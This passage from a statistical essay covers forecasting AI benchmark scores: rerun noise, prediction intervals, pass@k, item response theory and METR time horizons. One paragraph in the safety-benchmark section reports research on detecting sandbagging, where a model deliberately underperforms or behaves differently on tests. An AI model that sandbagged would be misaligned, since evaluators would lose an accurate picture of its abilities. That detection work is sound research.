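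The difference between the first score and the next has a variance of about 2p(1 − p)/m on m fresh items, because each score has its own noise. On a rerun of the same items, the variance is about 2E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/m. If prediction variance makes up a share w of the total, the typical change on a rerun is √w times the typical change on fresh items. For model A, the typical change on fresh items is 8.0 points, which agrees with the Bayesian calculation.

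A realistic value of w is one half. Wang found that a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution fits the success rates of individual items well, and w is exactly one half under that distribution. With this value, A's score would typically change by 5.7 points on a rerun.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split directly. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times with each of two prompts, and submitted the 15,840 solutions to the site's automatic judge. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median w was 0.26, which would make A's typical change on a rerun about 4 points.

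| Next observation for model A | Forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One new task | pass, with probability 0.79 | – |
| 50 fresh tasks | 31 to 46 passes, with probability 0.96 | 8.0 points |
| Rerun, w = 1 | same as for fresh tasks | 8.0 points |
| Rerun, w = 0.5 (Wang's beta model) | centred near 40 | 5.7 points |
| Rerun, w = 0.26 (Zhou and colleagues' median) | 36 to 44 passes, with probability about 0.97 | 4.0 points |
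| Rerun, w = 0 | exactly 40 passes | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues also show that analysts who ignore the distinction and treat five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results get a confidence interval of the wrong width. The interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which averaged 53%, it was 8.8 points wide, but it should have been 18.6 points wide for new problems and 3.6 for the same problems.

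Those intervals describe average success rates, but we can also use the same estimates to make forecasts. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard deviation of the score on the next single run is about 2.3 points on the same 99 problems and 6.9 points on 99 similar new ones. A developer checking that nothing has broken since last week needs the first figure. Someone predicting how the model will do on next month's problems needs the second, which assumes those problems will be similar to the current ones.

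Averaging over unlimited runs would narrow the second forecast's interval, the one for new problems, by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Zhou and colleagues recommend doing two or three runs to measure the model's consistency and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. They used a single benchmark and a fairly low temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are), so their w may not apply to other tests.

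### Wang's noise measurements

In most of Wang's comparisons, prediction noise is larger than data noise. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because their split applies to the score of one model, while Wang looks at the difference between two models on shared items. When both models find the same items hard, most of the data noise cancels in that difference, but the randomness in their answers does not.

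On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang used about 1,000 answers per question from each model. For pairs of different models, the standard error from prediction noise was typically about twice that from data noise. It was about six times as large for two versions of a coding model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. At that ratio, averaging 36 answers per question cuts the total standard error to about 24% of what it would be with one answer per question, so the test can detect effects about a quarter of the size.

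On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 12 points for an unpaired comparison of single runs to reach the usual 5% significance level. Pairing lowers this gap to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Temperature changes the balance between prediction noise and data noise. On CRUXEval, which asks models to work out what short programs do, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. Two reports could therefore show the same score and standard error but justify different forecasts for a rerun.

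Wang also warns about developers' common habit of plotting models' scores on a fixed benchmark during training and trusting a gap between two curves if it persists. Every point on the curves uses the same items, so the fluctuations along them show only prediction noise. If a gap persists, we can predict that the same items will keep favouring the same model, but new items might not.

### How much do scores change on a rerun?

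The easiest way to measure consistency is to run the benchmark twice and count the items whose result changed. If a share f of the items changed, and each change was independent and equally likely to raise or lower the score, the score on m items typically changes by √(f/m) between runs.

*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of AI agents that build websites, contains such a count. Two runs of the same model at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, gave different results on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). At that rate, A's score on 50 tasks would typically change by 4.8 points between runs. That estimate is probably too low for web projects, because the differing results came in clusters. In one project, the model passed 30% of the tasks on one run and none on the other.

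Other agent benchmarks show similar instability:

- *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyses 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst single run was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the model and the software around it, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature 0.
- In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent passed 15 of 32 test cases every time and failed one every time. The other 16 varied.
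- *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one configuration on the same 95 tool-use tasks. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points.

The last figure is higher than 4.7 points, the most that independent answers could produce, although with 23 runs the excess might be chance. A language model marked the answers in that benchmark and wrote new marking criteria for every run, so part of the variation came from the marking.

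Some reruns differ by far more than chance variation in individual answers can explain. Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, collected 50 answers per question from four open models. On the 12,187 questions of MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge and reasoning test, the best and worst single runs were 1.3 points apart for Qwen 2.5 7B and 10.0 points apart for Llama 3.1 8B. If answers are independent, the standard deviation of a run's score on that many questions can't exceed 0.45 points, so 50 runs should span about 2 points. Something must have affected whole runs of the Llama model at once, and a forecast that assumed independent answers would have predicted far too small a gap.

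An evaluator may also plan a fixed set of tasks and runs but be able to afford only some of them, which is a middle case between a rerun and a fresh test. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) constructs intervals for the score that the full plan would have given. The paper calls them confidence intervals, but that score is observable, since anyone who could pay for the remaining runs could finish the plan and check it.

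### Prediction intervals from repeated runs

Forecasting a rerun doesn't require Bayesian statistics. *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation* (Blackwell, Barry and Cohn, 2024) reported benchmark scores with a frequentist prediction interval, a type of interval that dates back to Ronald Fisher in 1935.

Suppose an evaluator runs a benchmark n times, and the scores have mean x̄ and standard deviation s. Someone else will run it n′ times and average the results. Assume that all the scores are independent and come from one normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The first average has variance σ²/n and the second σ²/n′. Their difference has mean zero, because the unknown μ cancels, and variance σ²(1/n + 1/n′). Replacing σ with its estimate s changes the normal distribution into Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The 95% prediction interval for the future average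 is therefore

x̄ ± t · s · √(1/n + 1/n′)

where t is the 97.5th percentile of that distribution. A confidence interval for μ has only 1/n under the square root. Blackwell and colleagues set n′ = n, which asks where the average would fall if someone repeated the whole experiment, and this makes their interval √2 times as wide as the confidence interval. (A Bayesian with the standard flat priors on μ and log σ would arrive at the same prediction interval.)

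They tested six models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on two sets of questions about compass directions. The small set had 100 questions, such as which way a person faces when watching the sun set. The large set had 5,760, generated from templates. They ran each set up to 30 times, first with default settings and then with temperature 0 and, where possible, a fixed random seed. They counted how many runs it took to narrow the interval to less than one percentage point.

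On the large set with default settings, every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo met the target within four runs. The small set required more runs, and two models didn't meet the target in 30. Blackwell and colleagues concluded that with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, more than three runs are rarely necessary.

That advice is weaker for small benchmarks. On 100 questions, scores move in steps of one point. If two of three runs score 83% and the third scores 84%, the interval is 4 points wide. Three runs can therefore meet the one-point target only if all three scores are identical. In that case, s is zero and the interval shrinks to a single value. Identical scores are some evidence that a fourth run will match, but they don't prove it.

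The width of the interval also depends on n′. With n = n′ = 3, the interval is x̄ ± 3.5s, but for someone who plans a single run it is x̄ ± 5.0s. As n and n′ both grow, the width shrinks towards zero. If n′ stays at 1, the interval never gets narrower than about ±2σ, however many runs the original evaluators made.

One of their experiments shows how such a forecast can fail. They ran GPT-3.5 Turbo on the small set 90 times through Microsoft's service and 90 times through OpenAI's, with the same nominal version and settings. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.013). If the spread was similar at both services, a 95% prediction interval based on either set of runs would have missed the other set's average. The formula assumes that future runs come from the same system as past ones, which the shared model name didn't guarantee.

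Two of the same researchers have used the method at least once since. In *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) tested 28 models on the large set and used prediction intervals as error bars where they could. Some models have no interval because they were too expensive to run twice. OpenAI's o1 scored highest, at 92%, and one run of it cost $458.

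With a single run, s is undefined, so the formula can't be used. But for pass/fail scores, prediction variance can't exceed p(1 − p). At 92% on 5,760 questions, that limits the standard deviation of the difference between two runs to 0.5 points. If the answers are independent, we can forecast without spending another $458 that a second run of o1 should score within about one point of the first.

### Pass@k is already a prediction

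The popular metric pass@k is close to a prediction, although people don't call it one. It is the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. It suits tasks like programming, where a user can generate several solutions and keep one that works.

The standard estimate for a problem with c successes in n attempts is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n already made, all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems.

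This estimate is unbiased, but it can be a very poor forecast for a single problem. After no successes in 10 attempts, the estimated chance of any success in the next 10 is zero. After one success in 10, it is 100%, because a sample of all 10 attempts must include the success.

The posterior predictive distribution changes less in response to a single success. With a uniform prior on the success rate, the chance that the next k attempts all fail after n failures is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After 10 failures, the chance that the next 10 attempts all fail is therefore 11/21, and the chance of at least one success is 0.48. If one of the first 10 attempts had succeeded, that chance would be 0.74.

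Still, 0.48 is high for a problem that the model has already failed ten times. It is high because the uniform prior makes a success rate of 5% or 10% as plausible as one very close to zero. Results on other problems can supply a better prior. Most problems in Zhou and colleagues' data were nearly always passed or nearly always failed, and the distribution they fitted for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Beta(0.10, 0.09), with most of its mass near 0 and 1. With that prior, the probability of at least one success in the next 10 attempts after 10 failures is only 0.07. The difference between 0.48 and 0.07 matters if, for example, the problem is a harmful request and an attacker can keep trying.

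To test such fitted distributions, Zhou and colleagues estimated the distribution from half the problems and predicted pass@3 on the other half, with an average error of 6.4 points. They also predicted the share of problems that a model would pass on all five runs, with an average error of 7.9 points, slightly worse than the 7.7 points from assuming that both halves would have the same share. Most of the error came from the difference between the two halves, which had about 50 problems each. The fitted distribution has the advantage of providing forecasts for any number of attempts.

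A related metric, pass^k, is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which matters when users need reliability. It has the opposite problem. After 10 successes in 10 attempts, the standard estimate of pass^10 is 100%, while a uniform prior gives 52%.

### Should evaluators drop pass@k?

Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k with the posterior mean of a model's success rate, along with a credible interval. They argue mainly that pass@k needs too many attempts to produce a stable ranking. They compared 11 models on problems from four mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts per problem, and used resampling to find how many attempts each metric needed before its ranking matched the final one and stopped changing. On problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, the posterior mean needed 44 attempts on average, and the best version of pass@k needed about 70. On the Brown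 University olympiad, the figures were 27 and 49. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, even the posterior mean often failed to produce a stable ranking within 80 attempts.

The comparison favours the posterior mean because the final ranking was itself based on average success over all 80 attempts. Pass@k measures the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, so it can properly rank models differently. In one of Wang's examples, model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. B's average is far higher, but if the user can check solutions, A does better with seven or more attempts per problem. With seven, A has a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) of solving each problem, while B still solves only half of them.

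Hariri and colleagues prove that with a uniform prior, the posterior mean ranks models in the same order as plain average accuracy, so the faster convergence doesn't come from Bayesian statistics either. The Bayesian version adds a measure of uncertainty, which often shows that a ranking is premature. In a simulation with 30 questions, two models had true averages of 60.8% and 62.1%. Ranking them correctly with 95% confidence took about 199 attempts per question.

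The posterior mean can also be a poor forecast of the score. Hariri and colleagues give every question its own uniform prior, so after N attempts per question and an average accuracy of a, the posterior mean is (1 + Na)/(N + 2). With one run of model A, that is (1 + 0.8)/3, or 60%, with a 95% credible interval from about 53% to 67%. A perfectly consistent model would score 80% again, far outside that interval. Fifty independent uniform priors together imply that the average is almost certainly close to 50%, and one attempt per question is too little data to correct that. After 80 attempts per question, the posterior mean would be 79%. Rankings are unaffected, because every model with the same number of attempts gets the same adjustment. To forecast from a few runs, the analyst needs a prior that uses results on some questions to inform estimates for others, as in the hierarchical models that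 Luettgau and colleagues use.

Users should choose between pass@k and average accuracy based on how they will use the model. A user who will try once and accept the answer needs the chance of success on one attempt, while a user with ten attempts and a reliable test to check them needs pass@10, preferably calculated as a posterior prediction.

### A sample report

For models A and B, a report based on prediction could be as short as this:

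> Model A passed 40 of 50 tasks and model B passed 36 of the same 50. A passed six tasks that B failed, and B passed two that A failed. On 50 new tasks from the same source, A has a 96% chance of passing between 31 and 46, and an 81% chance of scoring higher than B. If A is as consistent as a typical model on coding problems, it has about a 97% chance of passing between 36 and 44 of the original 50 tasks on a rerun. These forecasts start from uniform priors on each model's success rate and assume that the models, settings and marking stay the same.

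## Should predictions replace parameter estimates?

Billheimer wants statisticians to predict observable outcomes instead of drawing conclusions about parameters, and others would abolish hypothesis tests as well. For a plain success rate, an analyst loses little by switching to predictions, because the rate is the score on a very long test. Parameters that connect the results of different tests, such as a system's estimated ability, are harder to give up.

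### The case for predictions

Billheimer calls inference about parameters noble but misguided. One reason is that readers can interpret a prediction directly. Someone with 50 coding tasks to hand over can use the forecast that model A will pass 31 to 46 of them. A 95% credible interval of 67% to 89% for A's success rate is less useful, because they still have to work out how far a score on 50 tasks can differ from that rate.

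A later experiment can also test a prediction more clearly than it can test a parameter estimate. If A passes only 30 of the next 50 tasks, the result is outside the forecast range. Whether the credible interval was wrong is much less clear, since a system with a true rate of 67% would pass 30 or fewer nearly a fifth of the time. One missed forecast still proves little, because the forecast allowed a 4% chance of a result outside its range. It takes a series of forecasts to show that a method is bad.

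Billheimer also argues, more philosophically, that parameters exist only as "convenient indices of hypothetical distributions". Switching from a binomial model to a mixed model changes the parameters but not the fact that A passed 40 tasks. Billheimer would also use predictive probabilities to express how reliable a result is, even if nobody plans to repeat the experiment. For models A and B tested on the same tasks, the predictive probability would be the 81% chance that A scores higher on 50 new ones.

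Geisser shows the same preference in his textbook *Predictive Inference* (1993), which includes predictive analyses with no real counterpart among methods for parameters. According to Fong and colleagues, de Finetti considered parameters "metaphysical" and held that probability statements should only be about observables.

Even the uniform prior may have started out as a statement about observables. A prior that is flat for the success rate θ has a peak at zero for the log-odds, ln(θ/(1 − θ)), although the two carry the same information. It can't express equal ignorance on both scales, which is a well-known problem for the usual defense that it expresses ignorance about θ. *Prediction-powered machine learning for model selection and uncertainty* (Shirvaikar, 2025) describes Stephen Stigler's historical reading, in which Thomas Bayes assumed ignorance about future outcomes instead. In ten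 trials, for example, every total from 0 to 10 successes has the same probability, 1/11. This assumption leads to the same calculations for pass/fail data, and it doesn't depend on whether the analyst uses θ or the log-odds.

### Replacing hypothesis tests too

In *The Replacement for Hypothesis Testing*, Briggs, Nguyen and Trafimow (2019) argue for retiring p-values and Bayes factors (which compare how probable the data were under two hypotheses) because both make people over-certain. Analysts are always more certain about parameters than about observables, so they can draw a firm conclusion about a parameter even when their forecast is very uncertain.

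One worked example uses a survey that scored 137 people from 0 to 6 on their recall of products placed in films. A standard regression gives a p-value of 0.012 for the difference between dramas and action films, which most journals would accept as a finding. But the predictive probabilities from the same regression give a new drama viewer only about a 64% chance of outscoring a new action film viewer.

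A proposed alternative to a test is to calculate the probability of an outcome that matters to the user, with and without some piece of information, and look at the change, δ. If δ is zero, the information is irrelevant. Otherwise, the user decides whether δ is large enough to matter, and different users can reasonably disagree.

Comparing predictions works well for big benchmarks. If one system passes 80.0% of 10,000 tasks and another passes 81.2% of 10,000 different ones, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but choosing the better system raises the chance of passing the next task by only 1.2 points. With little data, this difference in predicted chances, δ, can be misleading. Suppose one system passes its only task and another fails its only task. With uniform priors, their chances of passing the next task are 2/3 and 1/3, so δ is 33 points based on only two results.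 Someone who has to pick a system now should pick the first, but someone deciding whether to run more tests also needs to know how easily δ could change, and a hypothesis test or a posterior distribution gives some idea of that.

A parameter is more certain than an observable when the observable is a score on fresh tasks and the parameter is the success rate on those same kinds of tasks. This does not hold for every observable. If a system gives the same answers every time, its score on a rerun is certain, but its success rate on the wider pool of tasks is not.

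### Forecasts for very long tests

As the future test gets longer, the forecast of the score turns into the posterior distribution of the success rate. For model A, with 40 passes in 50 tasks, the standard deviation of the forecast falls quickly at first and then stops:

| Number of fresh tasks | Standard deviation of A's score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8 points |
| 10 | 14.0 points |
| 50 | 8.0 points |
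| 500 | 5.9 points |
| 5,000 | 5.6 points |
| No limit (the success rate θ) | 5.6 points |

A company that will give model A 5,000 similar tasks can treat the credible interval for θ as a prediction interval for the model's pass rate on those tasks. This works because, by de Finetti's theorem, θ is the limit of the observed pass rate as the number of tasks grows, provided the outcomes are exchangeable.

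Fong and colleagues build their statistical method on this connection. They use predictions to fill in the outcomes not yet observed, then calculate the parameter from the completed data, for example as an average or a median. Their purpose is to learn about the parameter, not to forecast. Their work therefore supports Billheimer's view that observables come first, but not the conclusion that analysts should stop estimating parameters.

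The complaint that parameters exist only in models applies less to a success rate than to a quantity like latent ability, which can't be found directly by counting. Someone could record the share of next year's 5,000 tasks that A passes, and A's success rate is nearly the same number.

### The size of the future test

A forecast includes the chance variation of a future test, so its strength depends on how many tasks the analyst assumes that test will have. When A and B have taken different sets of 50 tasks, A's chance of scoring higher is 0.81 on a new test with 500 fresh tasks each, but only 0.23 with one task each. An advertiser for A could quote the 500-task forecast, and a competitor could point out that the most likely result on a single task is a tie.

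A defender of predictions can reply that the number of tasks to predict should depend on the user's situation. A person with one bug to fix gains little from choosing A. For a developer who will use one of two training methods for millions of tasks, the relevant forecast is nearly equal to the posterior probability that one method has the higher success rate.

The reply is less convincing when the analyst doesn't know who will read the report. Anyone who knows that A's posterior is Beta(41, 11) can compute the forecast for any number of tasks, and can update the posterior after another test by adding its passes to 41 and its failures to 11. They can't do either with only a forecast such as "31 to 46 passes, with probability 0.96". The raw counts serve the same purpose as the posterior for a simple benchmark, so a report that gives them along with one or two forecasts avoids most of the problem.

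### Errors in the statistical model

Analysts usually calculate predictions from a model with parameters, and if the model is wrong, the predictions are wrong too. The regression in the film survey assumes normally distributed scores, and for a man watching a drama it gives a 15% probability to scores above 6, which are impossible. Briggs and colleagues call this "probability leakage". The normal intervals that ran past 100% on small benchmarks have the same fault. After 97 passes in 100 items, about 11% of the forecast probability for the next 100 items lies above a score of 100%.

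But the same errors affect the parameter estimates, where they are harder to see. The p-value of 0.012 came from the regression that predicted the impossible scores, and a reader couldn't detect the fault from the table of p-values.

Fong and colleagues offer a partial solution, the martingale posterior, which needs neither a prior nor a conventional parametric model. The analyst only has to state a rule for predicting the next outcome from the ones so far. One simple rule, known as the Bayesian bootstrap, is to copy a past outcome at random. Under this rule, after 8 passes in 10 tasks, the next result is a pass with probability 0.8. The simulation is the same urn scheme as before, but starts with eight white balls and two black ones instead of nine and three.

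The share of passes is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A simulated pass raises the share from 8/10 to 9/11, and a simulated failure lowers it to 8/11, so the expected share is 0.8 × 9/11 + 0.2 × 8/11 = 0.8. This property guarantees that the share converges. Over many repetitions of the simulation, the final values follow a Beta(8, 2) distribution, with a 95% interval from 52% to 97%. With the uniform prior, the interval ran from 48% to 94%.

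The copying rule also makes assumptions. After 10 passes in 10 tasks, it has only passes to copy, so it forecasts that the system will never fail. Fong and colleagues develop smoother rules for more complicated data, but any rule needs an assumption about how likely a failure is after 10 passes, such as the one a uniform prior supplies.

### Parameters that carry over to new settings

Leo takes a middle position in *Prediction isn't everything, but everything is prediction*, a January 2024 post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. Leo writes that prediction is not the only goal of statistics, but that every goal can be put in terms of prediction, and that the posterior distribution of the parameters is an intermediate step toward predicting observables. Gelman replied that parameters can be interesting even to someone who cares only about prediction, because they can generalize to new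 settings in a way that a pure description of past outcomes can't.

Other readers of the blog offered counterexamples. A physicist who drops balls in a vacuum chamber wants to know the acceleration due to gravity, which can then be used to predict the results of many unrelated experiments. A biologist dilutes a sample of bacteria ten-thousandfold and counts the colonies that grow to learn how many bacteria were in the original sample. If 50 colonies grow, the estimate is 500,000. The number of bacteria in the original sample is a parameter in the statistical model, but it is also a real quantity that someone could, in principle, have counted.

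Briggs and colleagues partly accept such cases, agreeing that it makes more sense to speak of a parameter's true value in physics, where experimenters can control nearly all the known causes. One of the blog's readers argued that scientists also want explanations that help them think about problems they haven't met yet, and that a machine that predicts one type of outcome may not provide any.

AI evaluators often have to compare systems that took different tests, so they need something that carries over from one test to another, even though language models are not much like falling balls.

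### Item response theory

The mixed model that NIST used gives each system an ability and each item a difficulty. A common version of item response theory adds a third quantity for how sharply the item separates stronger systems from weaker ones. If a is the system's ability, d the item's difficulty and c its discrimination, the probability p of a pass satisfies

ln(p/(1 − p)) = c(a − d)

A system whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time, whatever the value of c. If its ability is one unit higher, it passes 62% of the time when c = 0.5 and 88% of the time when c = 2.

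Suppose system X passes 80% of a test whose items all have difficulty −1, while system Y passes 60% of a test whose items all have difficulty 1. With c = 1 throughout, X's ability is 0.39 and Y's is 1.41, so Y is stronger despite its lower score. Y should therefore pass about 92% of X's test, and X should pass about 35% of Y's. An analyst could report those two forecasts instead of the abilities, but with 50 systems and 20 tests, a list of abilities and difficulties is much shorter than a list of every forecast. To put the difficulties on a common scale, the analyst needs some link between the tests, such as systems that took both.

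Two systems with the same score can also get different ability estimates if they fail items with different discrimination, as Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*. For example, a test might have four items of difficulty 0, two with discrimination c = 2 and two with c = 0.5. If one system passes only the items with c = 2 and another passes only those with c = 0.5, both score 50%, but the maximum-likelihood estimates of their abilities are 0.86 and −0.86. On a fresh test with the same mixture of items, the model predicts scores of about 73% and 27%. Four items are far too few to make these numbers reliable, but an analyst who looked only at the average would forecast the same score for both systems, and more testing would show which forecast was right.

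Jo and Wilson also argue that the average score rests on theoretical assumptions, because averaging treats every item as equally informative about capability. Both approaches also treat departures from the underlying ability as random, but changing a question's wording or the model's settings can shift an AI system's performance systematically.

### Ability estimates from safety tests

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied the three-quantity formula to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. The benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, respond to harmless ones that look harmful, and answer truthfully.

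A single "safety ability" explained only 47% of the variance in the models' results across benchmarks. Three factors, which the researchers call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both had a strong negative correlation with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests. An average over these benchmarks would mix two opposite tendencies, and a model could improve on one benchmark by getting worse on another.

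The researchers then tested whether ability estimates can shorten an evaluation. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted a statistical model to results from 75% of the language models, then used a few items to predict the full benchmark scores of the rest. Items chosen with item response theory gave smaller errors than random items. For several benchmarks, about ten items were enough when each was chosen based on the language model's previous answers, which shortened the evaluation by 97–99%. The parameters are useful here because they predict scores that anyone can check.

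Item response theory also gives a probability for a whole pattern of answers, which can help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately behaves differently on a test. A model that fails easy items but passes hard ones looks suspicious even if its total score is normal. The researchers instructed models to be extra cautious on some HarmBench items, and the method caught at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. If one model in a hundred were sandbagging, that threshold would produce about 12 false alarms for every real case it caught, so a flag is only a reason to look more closely.

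Parameter estimates can be unstable. Human exams often have thousands of test takers, while AI benchmarks have many more items than models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked stability by splitting the language models into two halves and fitting each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half kept, on average, only 28% of that discrimination in the other half. On HarmBench, they kept 38%. Priors that discourage extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%.

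*Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared four estimation tools, including standard maximum likelihood and faster approximate methods, in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical tools could become impossible to run on large benchmarks. The faster tools could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few language models or when the models' abilities were not normally distributed. Real collections of models often have both problems, since they tend to include clusters of closely related models and a few much stronger ones. Evaluators who want to use ability estimates should therefore first check how well the estimates predict held-out results, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did.

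### METR's time horizon

The best-known parameter in AI evaluation is probably the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the agent can work by itself.

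The calculation is close to item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty. If h is the agent's time horizon and t is the time a human needs, METR's model for the probability p of success is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(ln h − ln t)

where β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to each agent's results on about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

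In early 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. In observable terms, the model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a new 12-hour task of the same kind. Even if the estimate were exact, the model could easily succeed at anywhere from 2 to 8 of ten such tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and warns against taking the number literally.

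The uncertainty looks smaller in terms of success rates. By METR's figures, the model's 80% horizon is a little over an hour, which makes the slope β about 0.6. With that slope, a horizon of 5.3 hours would mean a 38% chance of success on a 12-hour task, and a horizon of 66 hours would mean 73%. That range is still wide, but it is easier to use than a twelvefold range of hours. The range of hours is wider because success falls off slowly with task length, and because its upper end is extrapolated beyond the tasks, none of which took a human more than 30 hours.

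A 50% chance of success also doesn't determine how likely a second attempt is to succeed. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks have a 50% success rate, then after one failure the chance of success on a second attempt at the same task is 1 in 6. A user who assumed that every attempt had a 50% chance of success would waste many retries.

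### How much the horizon depends on the model

In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) shows that a model's estimated 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. When the analyst changed Opus 4.6's data so that it passed every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, instead of failing a few, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9. A single curve has to fit all the results, and occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten it, which pushes the 50% point further out. Removing those failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Anyone who forecasts success rates directly would see that the change only improved the results on short tasks.

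The choice of tasks has an even larger effect. Removing the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can matter.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found another problem. Tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. The paper's models, which allow for this, predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's formula with one slope for all systems.

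METR also plots each system's probability of success on tasks that take a human from 15 seconds to 16 hours, which is closer to what Billheimer wants. For Opus 4.6, METR's formula gives roughly 80% for a one-hour task, 65% for a four-hour task and 50% for a 12-hour task. Someone with a four-hour task can use the 65% figure without knowing what a time horizon is.

The horizon is better suited to following progress over many years, because newer systems pass nearly all the short tasks and older ones fail nearly all the long ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how errors in the human times affect the results. Errors that affect all the times in the same direction could plausibly change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have hired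 stronger people for the harder tasks, a bias that could change the trend and has not been tested.

In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful. A month earlier, Nguyen and Fithian had warned that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is for AI might change again for longer tasks. If it does, doubling the horizon from 50 to 100 hours could reflect a much larger or smaller improvement than doubling it from 5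 to 10, and the success rates on tasks of each length would show which.

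## How can predictive checks show that a model of the scores is wrong?

Analysts usually look for faults in the statistical model behind a forecast with a posterior predictive check. They simulate many data sets from the fitted model, then see whether the real one looks unusual among them. *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism* (Moran, Blei and Ranganath, 2019) traces the method to papers by Irwin Guttman in 1967 and Donald Rubin in 1984. In 1980 George Box, partly inspired by Geisser, proposed a version that simulates from the prior instead of the posterior.

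### Five runs on 50 tasks

Suppose an AI system passes 30, 46, 38, 44 and 32 tasks in five runs of a 50-task benchmark. The analyst's model says that a single success rate θ applies to all 250 attempts, so each score follows a binomial distribution. The check then has five steps:

1. Fit the model. With a uniform prior, 190 passes and 60 failures give a Beta(191, 61) posterior for θ.
2. Simulate replicated data. Draw a value of θ from the posterior, use it to simulate five scores, and repeat this 10,000 times or more.
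3. Choose a summary T of the five scores, such as their mean.
4. Calculate T for the real scores and for each replicated set.
5. Find the share of replicated sets in which T is at least as large as in the real data.

That share is the posterior predictive p-value:

p = P(T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y)

Here y is the real data and yʳᵉᵖ is a replicated set. A value close to 0 or 1 means that the model rarely produces data like the real data, as measured by T.

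| Summary of the five scores | Real data | Typical replicated value | Chance of a value at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 38 | 38 | 0.51 |
| Lowest score | 30 | 34 | 0.08 |
| Variance | 50 | 9 | 0.0003 |

The model fits the mean but fits the variance badly. With a success rate of 76%, the binomial variance is 50 × 0.76 × 0.24, or about 9.1. Only about three in 10,000 replicated sets have a variance of 50 or more. An analyst who checked only the mean, or even the lowest score, would probably have kept the model.

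The binomial model gives a 97% chance that a sixth run will score between 31 and 44, although two of the first five scores are outside that range. A beta-binomial model, which gives each run its own success rate, can reproduce the spread in scores if those rates have a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. The check can't explain why the rates would vary so much. The provider might have changed the system between runs, or a slow server might have caused timeouts in two of them.

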